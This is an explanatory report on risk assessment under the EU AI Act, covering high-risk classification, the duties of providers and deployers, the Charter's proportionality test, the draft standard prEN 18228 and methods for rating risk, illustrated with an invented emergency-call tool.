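# Testing AI systems for risks to safety and fundamental rights, and documenting proportionate mitigations

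## The legal duties and the terms they use

AI risk assessment means finding out how an AI system could injure people or infringe their rights, reducing those risks, and keeping a record that an authority can check. Makers of lifts and medical devices have long done this for physical injury. For AI systems, the assessment also covers fundamental rights, which in the European Union means the rights in the EU Charter, such as privacy, non-discrimination, free expression and an effective remedy. For example, a system that sorts job applications may shut a group of people out of work without physically injuring anyone. *AI Act*, an overview page by the European Commission, also justifies regulation on the grounds that people often cannot find out why an AI system reached a decision, which makes it hard to tell whether someone was unfairly disadvantaged.

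The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, in force since 1 August 2024) sets out all of these duties in law. Most fall on the provider, the person or body that builds an AI system, or commissions one, and then releases it or starts using it under its own name. Fewer fall on the deployer, the person or body that uses the system under its own authority, such as an employer, a bank or a public agency. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act, postponing the main duties and changing some definitions.

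### How the Act sorts AI systems

The Act classifies systems mainly by their use, and it bans some uses. The Commission's overview lists nine prohibited practices, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and the untargeted scraping of images to build facial recognition databases. The Digital Omnibus added the ninth prohibition, in force since 2 December 2026, on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent.

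Most AI systems are subject to few duties or none. For example, a chatbot must make clear that it is a machine, while a spam filter is subject to no specific requirement. Separate rules apply to the general-purpose models that underlie products such as ChatGPT.

High-risk AI systems fall in between, and the Act subjects them to its full requirements. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describes two ways a system can enter this class.

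One way for an AI system to be high-risk is to be a product covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I of the Act, or a safety component of such a product, if the product must pass an assessment by an outside body before sale. Lifts and many medical devices are examples of such products. In 2026, the European Parliament and Council narrowed what counts as a safety component. Software that only shortens the wait for a lift no longer counts, because its purpose is convenience, unless a fault in it could endanger passengers. Software that stops the doors from closing on a passenger still counts. Only a small part of the Act applies to cars, aircraft and, since the amendment, machinery, and the law of each sector is to adopt the Act's requirements.

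The other way is through Annex III, which lists sensitive uses in areas such as education, employment, essential services, policing and migration. The list includes scoring exams, sorting CVs and rating people's creditworthiness.

### An invented example: the emergency-call tool

Suppose a company sells a tool that listens to emergency calls and alerts the dispatcher when the caller seems to be describing a cardiac arrest. A regional emergency service uses it on 100,000 calls a year, of which 1,000 concern a cardiac arrest. Ten per cent of callers speak the local language as a second language. If they call as often as everyone else and for the same reasons, they account for 10,000 calls and 100 cardiac arrests. The dispatcher hears every call, sees any alert and decides what to do. The company is the provider and the emergency service is the deployer.

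Annex III covers this tool. Its point on essential services includes AI systems that evaluate and classify emergency calls, and systems that dispatch first responders or set priorities among them. The tool classifies each call as likely cardiac arrest or not, even though a person sends the ambulance.

Such a tool might also count as a medical device, since EU device law can cover software with a diagnostic purpose. When a tool falls under both Annex III and product law, the Digital Omnibus requires the provider to follow the assessment procedure in the product law. The example covers only Annex III.

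### The Article 6(3) exemption and the draft guidelines

A system on the Annex III list can still escape the high-risk class. Article 6(3) exempts it if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, which includes having no material influence on the outcome of decisions. The article names four situations, any one of which is enough:

- the system performs a narrow procedural task;
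- it improves the result of something a person has already finished;
- it detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or sway the human assessment without proper review;
- it does preparatory work for an assessment.

The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, meaning one that automatically processes personal data to evaluate things like their health, behaviour or performance at work.

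The provider makes this judgment about its own product, so it has an interest in the answer. As a check, the provider must document its reasoning before the system goes on the market, show that documentation to national authorities on request, and register the system in a public EU database. The European Parliament and Council shortened the database entry in 2026 but kept the registration requirement, which they called crucial for market surveillance and public accountability.

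The limits of the four situations are unclear, and the Commission's guidelines are meant to clarify them with examples. VinciWorks' *EU publishes landmark high-risk AI guidance as compliance clock resets*, a summary by a compliance training company, reports that formatting documents, transcribing interviews and routing files to a human reviewer may fall outside the high-risk rules, while ranking candidates, influencing scores or picking out signs of risk probably will not. On that reading, the emergency-call tool stays in the high-risk class because its alert is meant to change the dispatcher's decision within seconds, although its provider could argue that the alert only prepares for that decision. A tool that only transcribed the call would have a much stronger case for exemption.

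The Commission's draft guidelines on classifying high-risk AI systems are not binding. According to *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems*, by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act with authority, though national regulators will probably follow the Commission's reading. The Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026, more than three months after its legal deadline of 2 February. According to *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026*, a guide by the software vendor Secure Privacy, the consultation ran until 23 July and the Commission promised a final text by the end of the year. It appears not to have published one by early December 2026.

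MLex's *EU Commission splits AI Act's guidelines on high-risk systems* reported that the Commission's AI Office had decided to put guidelines on the requirements themselves, describing what adequate risk management or testing looks like, in a separate document from the guidance on classification. Interoperable Europe's *Guidelines implementing AI Act*, a page on an EU website for public administrations, gave 2026 as the year for that work, but these guidelines, too, seem not to have appeared. For now, a provider can form a fair idea of whether its system is high-risk but has much less official help with meeting the requirements.

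### Hazard, harm and risk

The AI Act's vocabulary comes largely from product safety. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a loose rung on a ladder. Harm is the damage that results, such as a broken wrist. Under the Act, harm also includes non-physical damage, for example to a person's livelihood or rights.

Risk is the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. A loose rung is a greater risk on a ladder that someone climbs every day than on one in storage, because a fall is more likely. It is also a greater risk near the top of the ladder than near the bottom, because the fall would be worse.

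A mitigation removes a risk or lowers its probability or severity. Residual risk is what remains afterwards. For example, repairing a ladder's broken rung is a mitigation, and the residual risk is that people can still lean too far and fall.

The intended purpose is the use that the provider specifies, including its context and conditions. For the ladder, that might be one adult climbing it while it leans against a solid wall. Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use outside that purpose that can be expected from how people behave, such as standing on the top rung to reach a gutter. Legally, the provider's own description of the intended purpose largely determines whether a system is high-risk and what its tests have to show.

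"Proportionate" has two meanings in this field. In regulation, it means matching effort to risk, so that a dangerous system gets more testing and stronger safeguards than a harmless one. In rights law, a limit on a right is proportionate if it is suitable, necessary and balanced.

### What providers and deployers must do

The provider's central duty is to run a risk management system, and the European Commission's *Article 9* (consolidated text as it stood on 27 July 2026) sets out the steps. The provider first identifies and analyses the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when people use the system for its intended purpose. It then estimates and evaluates the risks under both intended use and foreseeable misuse. After release, it adds any risks that monitoring reveals. It addresses risks in a fixed order of preference: it designs them out as far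 as is technically feasible, puts controls on those it cannot eliminate, and gives deployers information and, where appropriate, training. Testing helps the provider choose these measures and shows whether the system performs consistently. The provider must test before release, against metrics and probabilistic thresholds fixed in advance. It must also judge whether the residual risk is acceptable for each hazard and for the system as a whole. The provider repeats this cycle for as long as the system is in use.

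Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through development, design or technical information, so it does not make the tool company responsible for a shortage of ambulances. The provider must specifically consider people under 18 and other vulnerable groups. A provider that already runs a risk process under another EU law may merge the two. The article gives no figure for acceptable risk, and its drafting is a little inconsistent about misuse. The step on measures refers back to the risks of intended use, and misuse appears only in the evaluation step. However, a later paragraph requires the provider to eliminate or reduce the risks "identified and evaluated" for both intended use and misuse, so a provider that addressed only intended use would risk breaching the article.

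The provider of the emergency-call tool may not know that one region has twice as many second-language speakers as another, or that one control room is chronically short of staff, but the deployer does. Article 27 therefore requires some deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) before they first use a high-risk system from the Annex III list. The duty covers public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. It does not cover systems for critical infrastructure. In the assessment, the deployer describes how it will use the system, whom the system is likely to affect, what harm they could suffer, how people will oversee the system and what happens if things go wrong. It then notifies the national market surveillance authority, which checks systems on the market. A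 public emergency service would have to carry out an FRIA, but a private company that uses AI to sort CVs for its own vacancies generally would not, even though its system is also high-risk.

An organisation can also become the provider of a high-risk system by changing a system's intended purpose. If it sets a general chatbot to classifying emergency calls, for example, it takes on all the duties of Article 9. Unless the original provider clearly ruled out such a conversion beforehand, the 2026 amendment requires it to help by supplying technical documentation, information on known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing.

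### When the duties start

The duties on high-risk systems do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council postponed their start from the Act's original date of 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight prohibitions |
| 2 August 2026 | Most rules outside the high-risk requirements |
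| 2 December 2026 | The ninth prohibition |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk requirements for Annex III uses |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk requirements for AI in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Last date for older high-risk systems meant for public authorities |

The amending regulation attributes the delay to missing standards and guidance and to national authorities that governments had not yet set up. It states that starting on time would have raised costs without justification. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed a deadline in April 2025 and an extended one that August. By October 2026 they had published one of the harmonised standards, the technical standards that give a provider a presumption of compliance. More than 110 EU-based companies were also among those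 who lobbied for a two-year pause, according to *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, an article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

Digital Watch's *EU AI Act guidance delay raises compliance uncertainty* reported that some lawmakers warned about repeated delay. The official case for postponement is somewhat circular, because the Commission missed its own deadline for guidance and then the lack of guidance became a reason to postpone. The lack of standards is also a stronger reason to delay some duties than others. A provider needs a standard, or something like it, for legal certainty about its test thresholds, but it can list hazards, test on second-language speakers and record the results without one.

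The more serious objection is that every month of delay lets more systems stay outside the requirements, possibly indefinitely. The high-risk rules apply to a system that came onto the market before the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly. The amendment makes clear that once one unit has been sold in time, further units of the same model may follow without new obligations. A CV-sorting system on sale in November 2027 could thus stay outside the requirements indefinitely if its maker left the design alone. Frequent updates will bring many such systems under the rules, though a maker might also hold back a useful change to avoid that. Systems meant for public authorities get no permanent exemption. If the emergency service bought its tool in 2027, before the December deadline, the company and the service would both have to comply by 2 August 2030, even with the design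 unchanged.

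## How risks to safety differ from risks to fundamental rights

The AI Act applies the same risk management process to risks to health and safety and risks to fundamental rights. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* (Gornet and Maxwell, 2024) points out that the Act has two aims: to protect people's rights and to let AI systems move freely between EU countries. Product-safety law already served the second aim for goods such as toys and lifts, so the EU had a model to copy. However, that model developed around physical injury, and a risk to a right differs from a risk of injury in several ways that affect how a provider can assess it.

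### What counts as harm

Harm in product safety means injury or damage, but in rights law it means interference with something to which a person is legally entitled. For example, a hospital clerk who reads a neighbour's medical file out of curiosity and tells nobody has infringed the neighbour's privacy, even though the neighbour loses no money, suffers no injury and may never find out.

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have tried to cover both kinds of harm in one definition. Their draft standard prEN 18228, *AI Risk Management* (2026), takes its definition of harm from an international safety guide, but removes damage to property and the environment and adds interference with fundamental rights. Property damage now counts only when it can lead to an injury or such an interference. A note in the draft explains that an interference "does not require any material or immaterial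 detriment whatsoever". The draft went to CEN and CENELEC's members for comment in May 2026 and may change before publication, scheduled for March 2027.

An interference with a fundamental right can be lawful. Police officers who search a house under a valid warrant, for example, lawfully interfere with the owner's privacy. *Assessing the (severity of) impacts on fundamental rights* (Malgieri and Santos, 2025) therefore distinguishes interference, which comes in degrees, from violation, which a court either finds or does not. Filming someone in a crowd is a fairly light interference with private life. Filming the same person through an open living-room window is more serious, and filming them on the toilet is worse still. The draft standard treats any interference as harm, so its wording would require providers to analyse lawful interferences too.

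Malgieri and Santos note that the Act defines risk in terms of harm, but that its article on fundamental rights impact assessments refers more broadly to "impact on fundamental rights".

### Counting harm and trading it off

A lift maker can count injuries per million trips and compare one model with the next. Some facts about rights are just as easy to count, such as how many people's data a company exposed, but harms to different rights have no common unit of severity. Recital 48 of the EU AI Act lists rights that AI can affect, including the presumption of innocence, good administration and an effective remedy, and there is no accepted way to work out how many leaked medical files are as serious as one unfair hearing. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) reports that the European Commission conceded in its 2021 impact assessment for the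 Act that it could not quantify effects on fundamental rights, at least not in money.

Courts sometimes award money for breaches of rights. In *Bindl v Commission*, the EU's General Court ordered the Commission to pay €400 to a person whose data it had unlawfully transferred outside the EU. The Court of Justice has also held that non-material damage under EU data protection law need not reach any minimum level of seriousness, and that fear of personal data being misused can count as damage. But such an award compensates one person for a past breach and does not allow the Commission to make the same transfer again in return for payment.

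Safety regulators often accept a small harm for a larger benefit. Cars have airbags, for example, because airbags save many more people than they injure. Such trade-offs are harder to justify when they affect fundamental rights. If a bank's scoring model rejected women because of their sex, the bank could not defend it by showing that the model lowered costs for everyone else.

The contrast is only partial, because benefits to others can justify limiting many rights, such as privacy. The draft standard calls these qualified rights. It uses "absolute rights" for those that nobody may limit, even in an emergency, such as freedom from torture. Safety law also restricts weighing gains against losses, since under Article 9 of the AI Act a good average cannot excuse one intolerable hazard.

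### Who judges the risk, and on what evidence

In product safety, the manufacturer usually judges first whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and an outside body or a regulator may check that judgment. The draft standard follows this pattern. It requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not fix any levels, and it defines acceptable risk by reference to "the current values of society". That definition works well enough for products such as ladders, since most people accept that using them will lead to some falls, but it works less well for rights, which exist partly to protect people whom the majority would treat badly.

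Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a provider's acceptance of residual risk as "the idiom of product safety, not a bill of rights". In rights law, a legislature has to authorise a limit on a right, and courts make the final decision on it.

The people who write the standards are not obviously the right judges either. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, reported that most experts saw prohibitive barriers to civil society participating meaningfully in the committee that drafts the AI standards, including the time required, the committee's opacity and industry's dominance. In January 2026, CEN and CENELEC (2026) signed a three-year agreement with the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) to help AI standards recognise rights. The agreement should improve the drafters' knowledge of the law, but it cannot give a technical committee the authority of a parliament or a court.

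Assessing risks to rights also requires different evidence from assessing risks to safety. An assessor can learn most of what they need to know about an injury risk from failure rates, laboratory tests and accident reports. For a risk to a right, they also need to know the system's purpose, the legal basis for using it, whether a less intrusive method would work, and whether the people affected can challenge the result. For example, the same face-matching software, with the same error rate, may be lawful for unlocking a phone but unlawful for identifying people at a protest. *Fundamental rights impact assessment*, a text on practical tools for protecting rights, concludes that developers cannot hard-code compliance into software and that someone has to examine each use separately.

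Affected people's perceptions are relevant but not decisive. The draft standard allows a provider to take them into account, but points out that covert surveillance can interfere with the privacy of people who know nothing about it. A survey of users would miss that interference. Methods for managing risks to rights are also less mature than those for health and safety, according to *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025).

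### The Charter's test for limiting a right

EU courts have long accepted that public authorities may restrict rights. FRA's *Scope and interpretation of rights and principles*, which reproduces the official explanation of Article 52 of the Charter, traces the article's wording to earlier Court of Justice rulings. The conditions for restricting rights are in Article 52(1) of EUR-Lex's *Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union* (2012) and break down into six steps.

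Suppose a city housing office hopes to serve callers better by using software that infers its call handlers' moods from their voices and reports those moods to managers.

1. Legal basis: a law must provide for the limit. The plan already fails here, because Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act prohibits AI systems that infer emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The other steps assume that a law did allow it.
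2. Essence: the limit must leave the core of the right intact. Analysing work calls probably does, since it leaves most of an employee's private life alone. Listening to employees at home would come much closer to the core.
3. Legitimate aim: the limit must serve a general interest that the EU recognises, or protect the rights of others. Better public service could qualify. According to the EU's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2025), Article 52(1) follows the privacy article of the European Convention on Human Rights, which lists aims such as public safety, health and the country's economic well-being. Private profit is a weaker aim. In *Google Spain* (2014), the Court of Justice held that a search engine's economic interest alone could not justify a potentially serious interference with a person's rights.
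4. Suitability: the measure must actually help. If the software mistook a regional accent for irritation, managers would learn little about the quality of service.
5. Necessity: no less intrusive measure may be available that would work as well. Guidelines from the Council of the European Union (2015) require its own preparatory bodies to be able to show that they explored less restrictive alternatives. The housing office could ask callers to rate the service, or have supervisors listen to a few calls with the staff's knowledge. The plan would probably fail at this step.
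6. Balance: the gain must be worth the interference. Constant monitoring of employees' emotions is a serious intrusion, and somewhat friendlier calls are a modest gain.

The order of the steps matters because a measure that fails one step cannot make up for it at a later one. A measure that has no legal basis or destroys the core of a right is unacceptable, however large its benefit. Under the EDPS guidelines on proportionality, an assessor first considers how important the aim is and how far the measure would achieve it, and only then the scope, extent and intensity of the interference. Separating these two judgments, which people tend to merge, means the assessor has to examine the claimed benefit instead of assuming it.

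A system's purpose can change how the law treats it even when the technology stays the same. Emotion recognition used on workers for medical or safety reasons is exempt from the ban and classified as high-risk instead. Gasiola and colleagues consider the interference with the worker still excessive, but think the purpose justifies the milder classification. A hazard analysis limited to the software and its effect on workers would give the banned and exempt uses the same rating.

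The Charter's test is also separate from matching effort to risk, which *Truly risk-based regulation of artificial intelligence* (Ebers, 2025) describes as a principle for legislation. A provider could follow that principle by testing a dangerous system very thoroughly, and its customer could still fail the Charter's test because a milder alternative was available.

The Charter mainly binds public bodies, but other laws extend parts of the test to companies. For example, Malgieri and Santos note that EU data protection law sometimes requires private organisations to assess whether their use of personal data is necessary and proportionate.

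### When one fault causes both kinds of harm

The two kinds of risk often come from the same technical fault. Suppose the maker of an AI-based oxygen monitor tests it on 1,000 patients with dangerously low oxygen, 900 with lighter skin and 100 with darker skin. The monitor misses 9 of the patients with lighter skin (1%) and 6 of those with darker skin (6%). It misses 1.5% of patients overall, so it would still pass if the maker had set a limit of 2%.

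Each missed patient may go without treatment, which is an ordinary injury risk. The gap between the groups may also amount to discrimination, which Article 21 of the Charter prohibits on grounds including race and colour. However, EU equality law can accept a neutral method that disadvantages one group if the method serves a legitimate aim and is appropriate and necessary. A maker that knew of a better sensor and chose not to use it would find it hard to justify the gap on those grounds.

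Under the draft standard's definition of harm, the provider would link this hazard to two harms, an injury and an interference with the right to equal treatment. It should then check any fix against both. A better sensor would reduce both harms. Letting the monitor miss 6% of patients in each group would remove the inequality but leave more people without treatment.

### The dispute over rights in product-safety law

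Some legal scholars doubt that the EU AI Act can successfully combine product safety with rights protection. Almada and Petit, in *The EU AI Act*, call it a medley that risks delivering too little of either. Nathalie Smuha and Karen Yeung warn in their chapter, *The European Union's AI Act*, that the Act may protect rights far less than it promises. Marion Ho-Dac of Artois University is more hopeful. According to Legal Theory Blog's *Ho-Dac on The EU AI Act* (2026), she argues that the Act may produce a new "human rights risk-based approach" and proposes ways to put it into practice.

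The argument began in data protection law, where the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) made "risks to the rights and freedoms of natural persons" a legal concept. Malgieri and Santos summarise the main objections. Niels van Dijk, Raphaël Gellert and Kjetil Rommetveit warned that merging risks with rights could change the meaning of both unpredictably. Risk is a matter of probability, whereas people usually think of a right as either respected or violated. Karen Yeung and Lee Bygrave stressed that rights rest on human dignity and are not tangible objects. Malgieri and Santos add that quantifying damage favours financial and medical harm, where numbers are easiest to find. An assessor who relies on those numbers will tend to overlook harm to free expression or to a community as a whole.

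These critics object to some kinds of measurement more than to others. Yeung and Bygrave themselves suggest grading a violation by culpability, scale and magnitude, so that reading five years of someone's diaries is worse than reading one letter. Gellert has argued that companies can weigh rights against other interests. Malgieri and Santos hold that the severity of an interference "can and should be measured". They would rate it as low, medium or high using three kinds of evidence: how serious the breach of law is, including how long it lasts and whether it is reversible; how the individual, the group and society perceive it; and how it changes people's lives.

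One argument for ranking interferences with fundamental rights on a scale is that courts already do something similar. Gasiola and colleagues argue that whenever a court decides that data protection outweighs the freedom to conduct a business, it ranks the two for that case, and that over many rulings an observer can work out how much weight the court gives to each factor. The scale only has to rank one interference above another, so it doesn't need to express either in money.

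The Court of Justice's rulings on phone data support the view that interferences with rights can be graded by seriousness. In *Tele2 Sverige* (2016), the Court held that only the fight against serious crime could justify making phone companies keep traffic and location data, because the interference was so serious. In *Ministerio Fiscal* (2018), police investigating the theft of a phone wanted the names of people who had used SIM cards in it. The Court found this interference much less serious and held that ordinary crime could justify it. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), it wrote of "measuring the seriousness of the interference".

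A provider may not be able to rank interferences with rights as a court does. A court hears both sides, has no stake in the product and rules on known facts, whereas a provider rates its own product in advance and saves money if the rating is lower. A ruling that one interference is worse than another also does not establish how much worse, so a provider cannot use it to decide whether a rare but grave interference matters more than a common but moderate one. The ranking can also change with the facts, since data protection may outweigh a business interest in one case but not in another.

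Gasiola and colleagues accept part of this objection. They warn of "risk hacking", in which a provider chooses whichever method gives the lowest rating. For example, a provider might collect very little data, find no incidents and put the probability of harm at zero. They propose judging severity before probability, which they believe the Act already implies. They also argue that interference with the core of a right always outweighs the system's purpose. But they allow a very low probability to move such a system from prohibited to high-risk, which is the kind of trade-off the critics fear.

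The critics' position also has a practical weakness, because before release a provider can only estimate how likely its system is to violate someone's rights. A provider that has found forty ways in which its system might infringe rights needs to decide which to address first, and a concept that allows only "violated" or "not violated" doesn't help it rank them. Malgieri and Santos make a similar point about impact assessments, which by law must consider how likely and how severe the effects are.

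Grading risks therefore helps set priorities, but it cannot make an unlawful practice lawful. An employer whose CV filter rejected three applicants a year because they were pregnant would be breaking equality law, even if the provider's risk file had rated the problem as rare and minor.

### What Annex C of the draft standard covers

The draft standard addresses this problem most directly in Annex C, "Fundamental rights considerations", which takes up five of its 71 pages. CEN's national members sell the full draft, and the free sample includes the annex's headings. After a general introduction, the annex covers how legal protection varies between rights, and then how to set criteria for acceptable risk when the harm is an interference with a right. According to a note elsewhere in the draft, the annex also gives information about further sources of law on fundamental rights.

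The draft's definitions distinguish absolute rights from qualified ones, and rights that only states must protect from those that private organisations also have a legal duty to protect, for example under data protection or anti-discrimination law. This suggests that the part on variation deals with these distinctions, which would affect the criteria. A provider could reasonably set a tolerable level for some interferences with a qualified right, if the law permits them, but it is difficult to see how it could set one for an absolute right.

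Annex C is "informative", the term in standards for guidance that imposes no requirements. The binding part of the draft requires the provider to have criteria for acceptable risk, but its definition of severity does not require a number, so a scale in words would be enough. Unless the binding part repeats the annex's recommendations, a provider could depart from them and still conform to the standard. If the Commission then cited the standard in the Official Journal, that provider would be presumed to meet the AI Act's requirements on risk management. The presumption would not extend to the Charter or to equality law, and a court could still find that the system violated someone's rights.

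## Identifying and rating the risks

Clause 6 of the draft standard *AI Risk Management* covers how a provider identifies and rates the risks of its system. The provider starts with the system's intended purpose and reasonably foreseeable misuse, then looks at the characteristics of the system that affect risk. From these it identifies the hazards and their possible consequences, then estimates each risk. VDE's *Risk Management for High‑risk AI Systems* (2026), an article from a German association of electrical engineers, presents this approach as an extension of the medical-device standard ISO 14971 to cover fundamental rights as well as physical safety.

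### From intended purpose to harm

The table follows one chain for the emergency-call tool.

| Step | Emergency-call tool |
|---|---|
| Intended purpose | Alerting a trained dispatcher, who also hears the call, to a likely cardiac arrest |
| Foreseeable misuse | A busy dispatcher treats calls without an alert as less urgent |
| Characteristics | The model works on phone audio and learned mostly from native speakers |
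| Hazard | The model misreads accented speech |
| Risk scenario | A second-language speaker describes a cardiac arrest, no alert appears, and the dispatcher takes this as reassurance |
| Hazardous situation | A patient in cardiac arrest waits while the dispatcher handles the call as routine |
| Harm | Death or brain damage, and unequal treatment of second-language speakers |

Under the draft standard, misuse can be unintentional. The dispatcher in this example means no harm, but after months of mostly correct alerts, they now assume that a call without an alert can wait.

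The risk scenario is the course of events that turns a hazard into a danger for someone. When the tool misses a cardiac arrest, the dispatcher still hears the call. The patient is worse off than before the emergency service bought the tool only if the missing alert changes what the dispatcher does. A provider that recorded only "missed cardiac arrest" in its file would probably try to improve just the model, although the screen design and the dispatchers' training may matter as much.

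According to a note in the draft, the probability of harm includes people's exposure to the hazardous situation and the possibility of avoiding or limiting the harm. Before testing, the provider can only guess at both. Suppose it guesses that the tool would miss 20 of the 100 cardiac arrests that second-language speakers report each year, and that dispatchers working without the tool would recognise 15 of those 20 by ear. If relying on alerts lowered that number to 12, dispatchers would miss eight of the 20, three of them because of the tool. Even if dispatchers recognised all 20, second-language speakers could still be treated unequally, because they could be getting a worse service from the tool than other callers.

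*Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) breaks risk down into hazard, exposure, vulnerability and response, which is a useful check on such a chain. For the emergency-call tool, exposure is the 10,000 calls a year from second-language speakers, and response includes a dispatcher who asks simple yes-or-no questions when a caller is hard to understand. Vulnerability is easy to leave out because nothing in the software shows that a caller is alone with the patient and knows few words of the local language. Vulnerability can also be temporary, and the draft standard lists migration, job loss and changes in health as possible causes.

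### Expected risk and severity-first rating

The AI Act does not explain how to combine probability and severity. Gasiola and colleagues found no method in the Commission's 2021 impact assessment or its later guidelines, and they compare several possible ones.

The most straightforward is expected risk:

Expected risk = Σ P(E) × s(E)

The assessor multiplies the probability P(E) of each harmful event E by its severity s(E), then adds up the results.

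When expected risk is calculated as severity times probability, an extreme harm can count as minimal because it is unlikely. Gasiola and colleagues call this the "blind spot" of expected risk. Suppose a provider gives a wrongful arrest a severity of 1,000 and a short delay at a counter a severity of 1. A 1 in 10,000 chance of a wrongful arrest then scores 0.1 (1,000 × 0.0001), the same as a 1 in 10 chance of a delay (1 × 0.1).

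If a wrongful arrest were as bad as 1,000 short delays, the two scores should be equal. But nobody can show that the right number is 1,000 rather than 50,000, and many people would refuse to accept a wrongful arrest however many short delays it prevented.

In severity-first rating, the assessor rates the severity of every harm, sets a cut-off, and estimates probability only for the harms above it. In probability-first rating, the assessor estimates the probability of every harm and rates severity only for those above a probability cut-off. The order matters because harms below the first cut-off don't get a full assessment. A severity cut-off of 100 keeps the wrongful arrest and excludes the delay, while a probability cut-off of 1 in 100 does the opposite, even though both harms have the same expected risk.

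Gasiola and colleagues read the AI Act as putting severity before likelihood because of the way it sorts systems. Article 5 bans police from using live facial recognition in public places, with some exceptions, and the ban does not depend on how likely harm is. Some of the article's other bans mention likelihood, such as the one on systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities and are "reasonably likely" to cause significant harm, but Gasiola and colleagues treat that as a second check, after severity. They also argue that Annex III lists only uses that could have severe effects, and that likelihood becomes relevant later, when a provider claims the Article 6(3) exemption.

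This is good evidence of how the legislature drew up its lists, but weaker evidence of how a provider must rate risks under Article 9, which does not put severity before probability. Rating severity first still helps providers in practice, because a team can usually judge how bad a harm would be long before it has data on how often the harm occurs.

The paper also argues that the Act's classes reflect more than risk. It says the legislature weighed the expected risk of a type of system against the benefits of its purpose, and then weighed how far regulation would reduce the risk against what it would cost companies and authorities. A provider should be careful about copying this approach into its own ratings, because benefits may help to justify a risk but do not reduce it. A rating that combines the two hides how much harm the provider expects.

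### Choosing the event

A probability is ambiguous unless the assessor states which event it refers to. Gasiola and colleagues give the example of a 40% chance of rain, which could mean rain on four in ten such days or rain for about 40% of the day.

A provider can accurately rate the same harm from an AI system as "very unlikely" or "almost certain", depending on whether it measures the probability per decision or per year. Suppose a CV-sorting system has a 1 in 10,000 chance, in any one decision, of rejecting a qualified applicant because of a disability, and it makes 50,000 decisions a year. If the decisions are independent, the chance of a year without any such error is 0.9999^50,000, or about 0.7%. The chance of at least one is therefore about 99%, and the expected number is five.

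The per-decision figure matters to an individual applicant. For comparing risks, the expected number of people harmed in a year is usually more useful than the chance that at least one person is harmed, which would be close to 100% whether five errors were expected or 500. The choice of measure is more important under severity-first rating, which can screen out small harms before anyone adds them up. Gasiola and colleagues give the example of social media, where each post may affect a user's mental health only slightly but the effects can accumulate.

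The assumption that errors are independent is also doubtful for AI systems, which tend to repeat their mistakes. If the CV-sorting system has learned to penalise long gaps in employment, it may reject almost everyone who took time off for cancer treatment. Even if the average stayed at five errors a year, more years would then have no errors and some would have dozens. Every employer that uses the system might also give the same applicant the same wrong answer.

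### Harms that nobody has observed

Before release, a provider often has no record of the harms that worry it most. Gasiola and colleagues contrast two ways of estimating the probability of such a harm. A frequentist, who bases probability on observed frequency, may put it at zero. A Bayesian starts with a prior estimate and updates it with data, so the result stays above zero even if the harm never occurs. For example, if the Bayesian starts by treating every probability between 0 and 1 as equally plausible, the estimate after n uses without harm is 1/(n + 2), which is 1 in 100 after 98 uses and 1 in 10,000 after 9,998.

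The contrast is a little unfair to frequentists. Most would report a range rather than zero, since 300 harmless uses are still compatible with a true rate of harm of about 1%. A Bayesian provider can also choose a starting estimate that makes the tool look safer. Whether anyone would have noticed the harm matters more. If both the tool and the dispatcher miss a cardiac arrest, the call looks like any other in the emergency service's records until someone compares those records with the hospital's.

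Risk hacking can therefore take several forms. A provider might treat unobserved harms as impossible, define the event as a single decision, or use the lower end of the uncertainty range. Each choice may be defensible on its own, which makes the practice hard to prove.

Because no single interpretation of probability suits every case, Gasiola and colleagues suggest requiring estimates under several. For example, the provider of the CV-sorting system could give the error rate per decision and per year, each with a best estimate and an upper limit. A regulator could then see how much the rating depends on the method. Choosing the method before seeing the results would also make the rating harder to manipulate.

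### Weaknesses of risk matrices

Many organisations record their ratings in a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one axis and severity on the other. Each axis usually has a few levels, and the cells are often coloured from green to red. A matrix is quick to fill in and easy to present, but Krisper (2021) discusses 24 problems with it in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*.

One problem with risk matrices is range compression, in which very different risks end up in the same cell. If one level covers probabilities from 5% to 25%, a risk near the top of that range gets the same probability rating as one that is almost five times less likely.

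Risk matrices can also cause risk inversion, in which the larger risk gets the lower score. This can happen when people multiply the level numbers as if they were quantities. Suppose each step up either scale stands for a fivefold increase, so that levels 1 to 5 stand for 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. A rare catastrophe with likelihood 1 and severity 5 scores 5, while a moderate risk with likelihood 2 and severity 3 scores 6. But multiplying the values those levels stand for gives 1 × 625 = 625 for the catastrophe and 5 × 25 = 125 for the moderate risk, so the matrix ranks the smaller risk first.

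Krisper proposes fully quantifying risks instead of using matrices. The provider of the emergency-call tool could do this for injuries, because it can count missed cardiac arrests, but interference with a right has no agreed unit of measurement.

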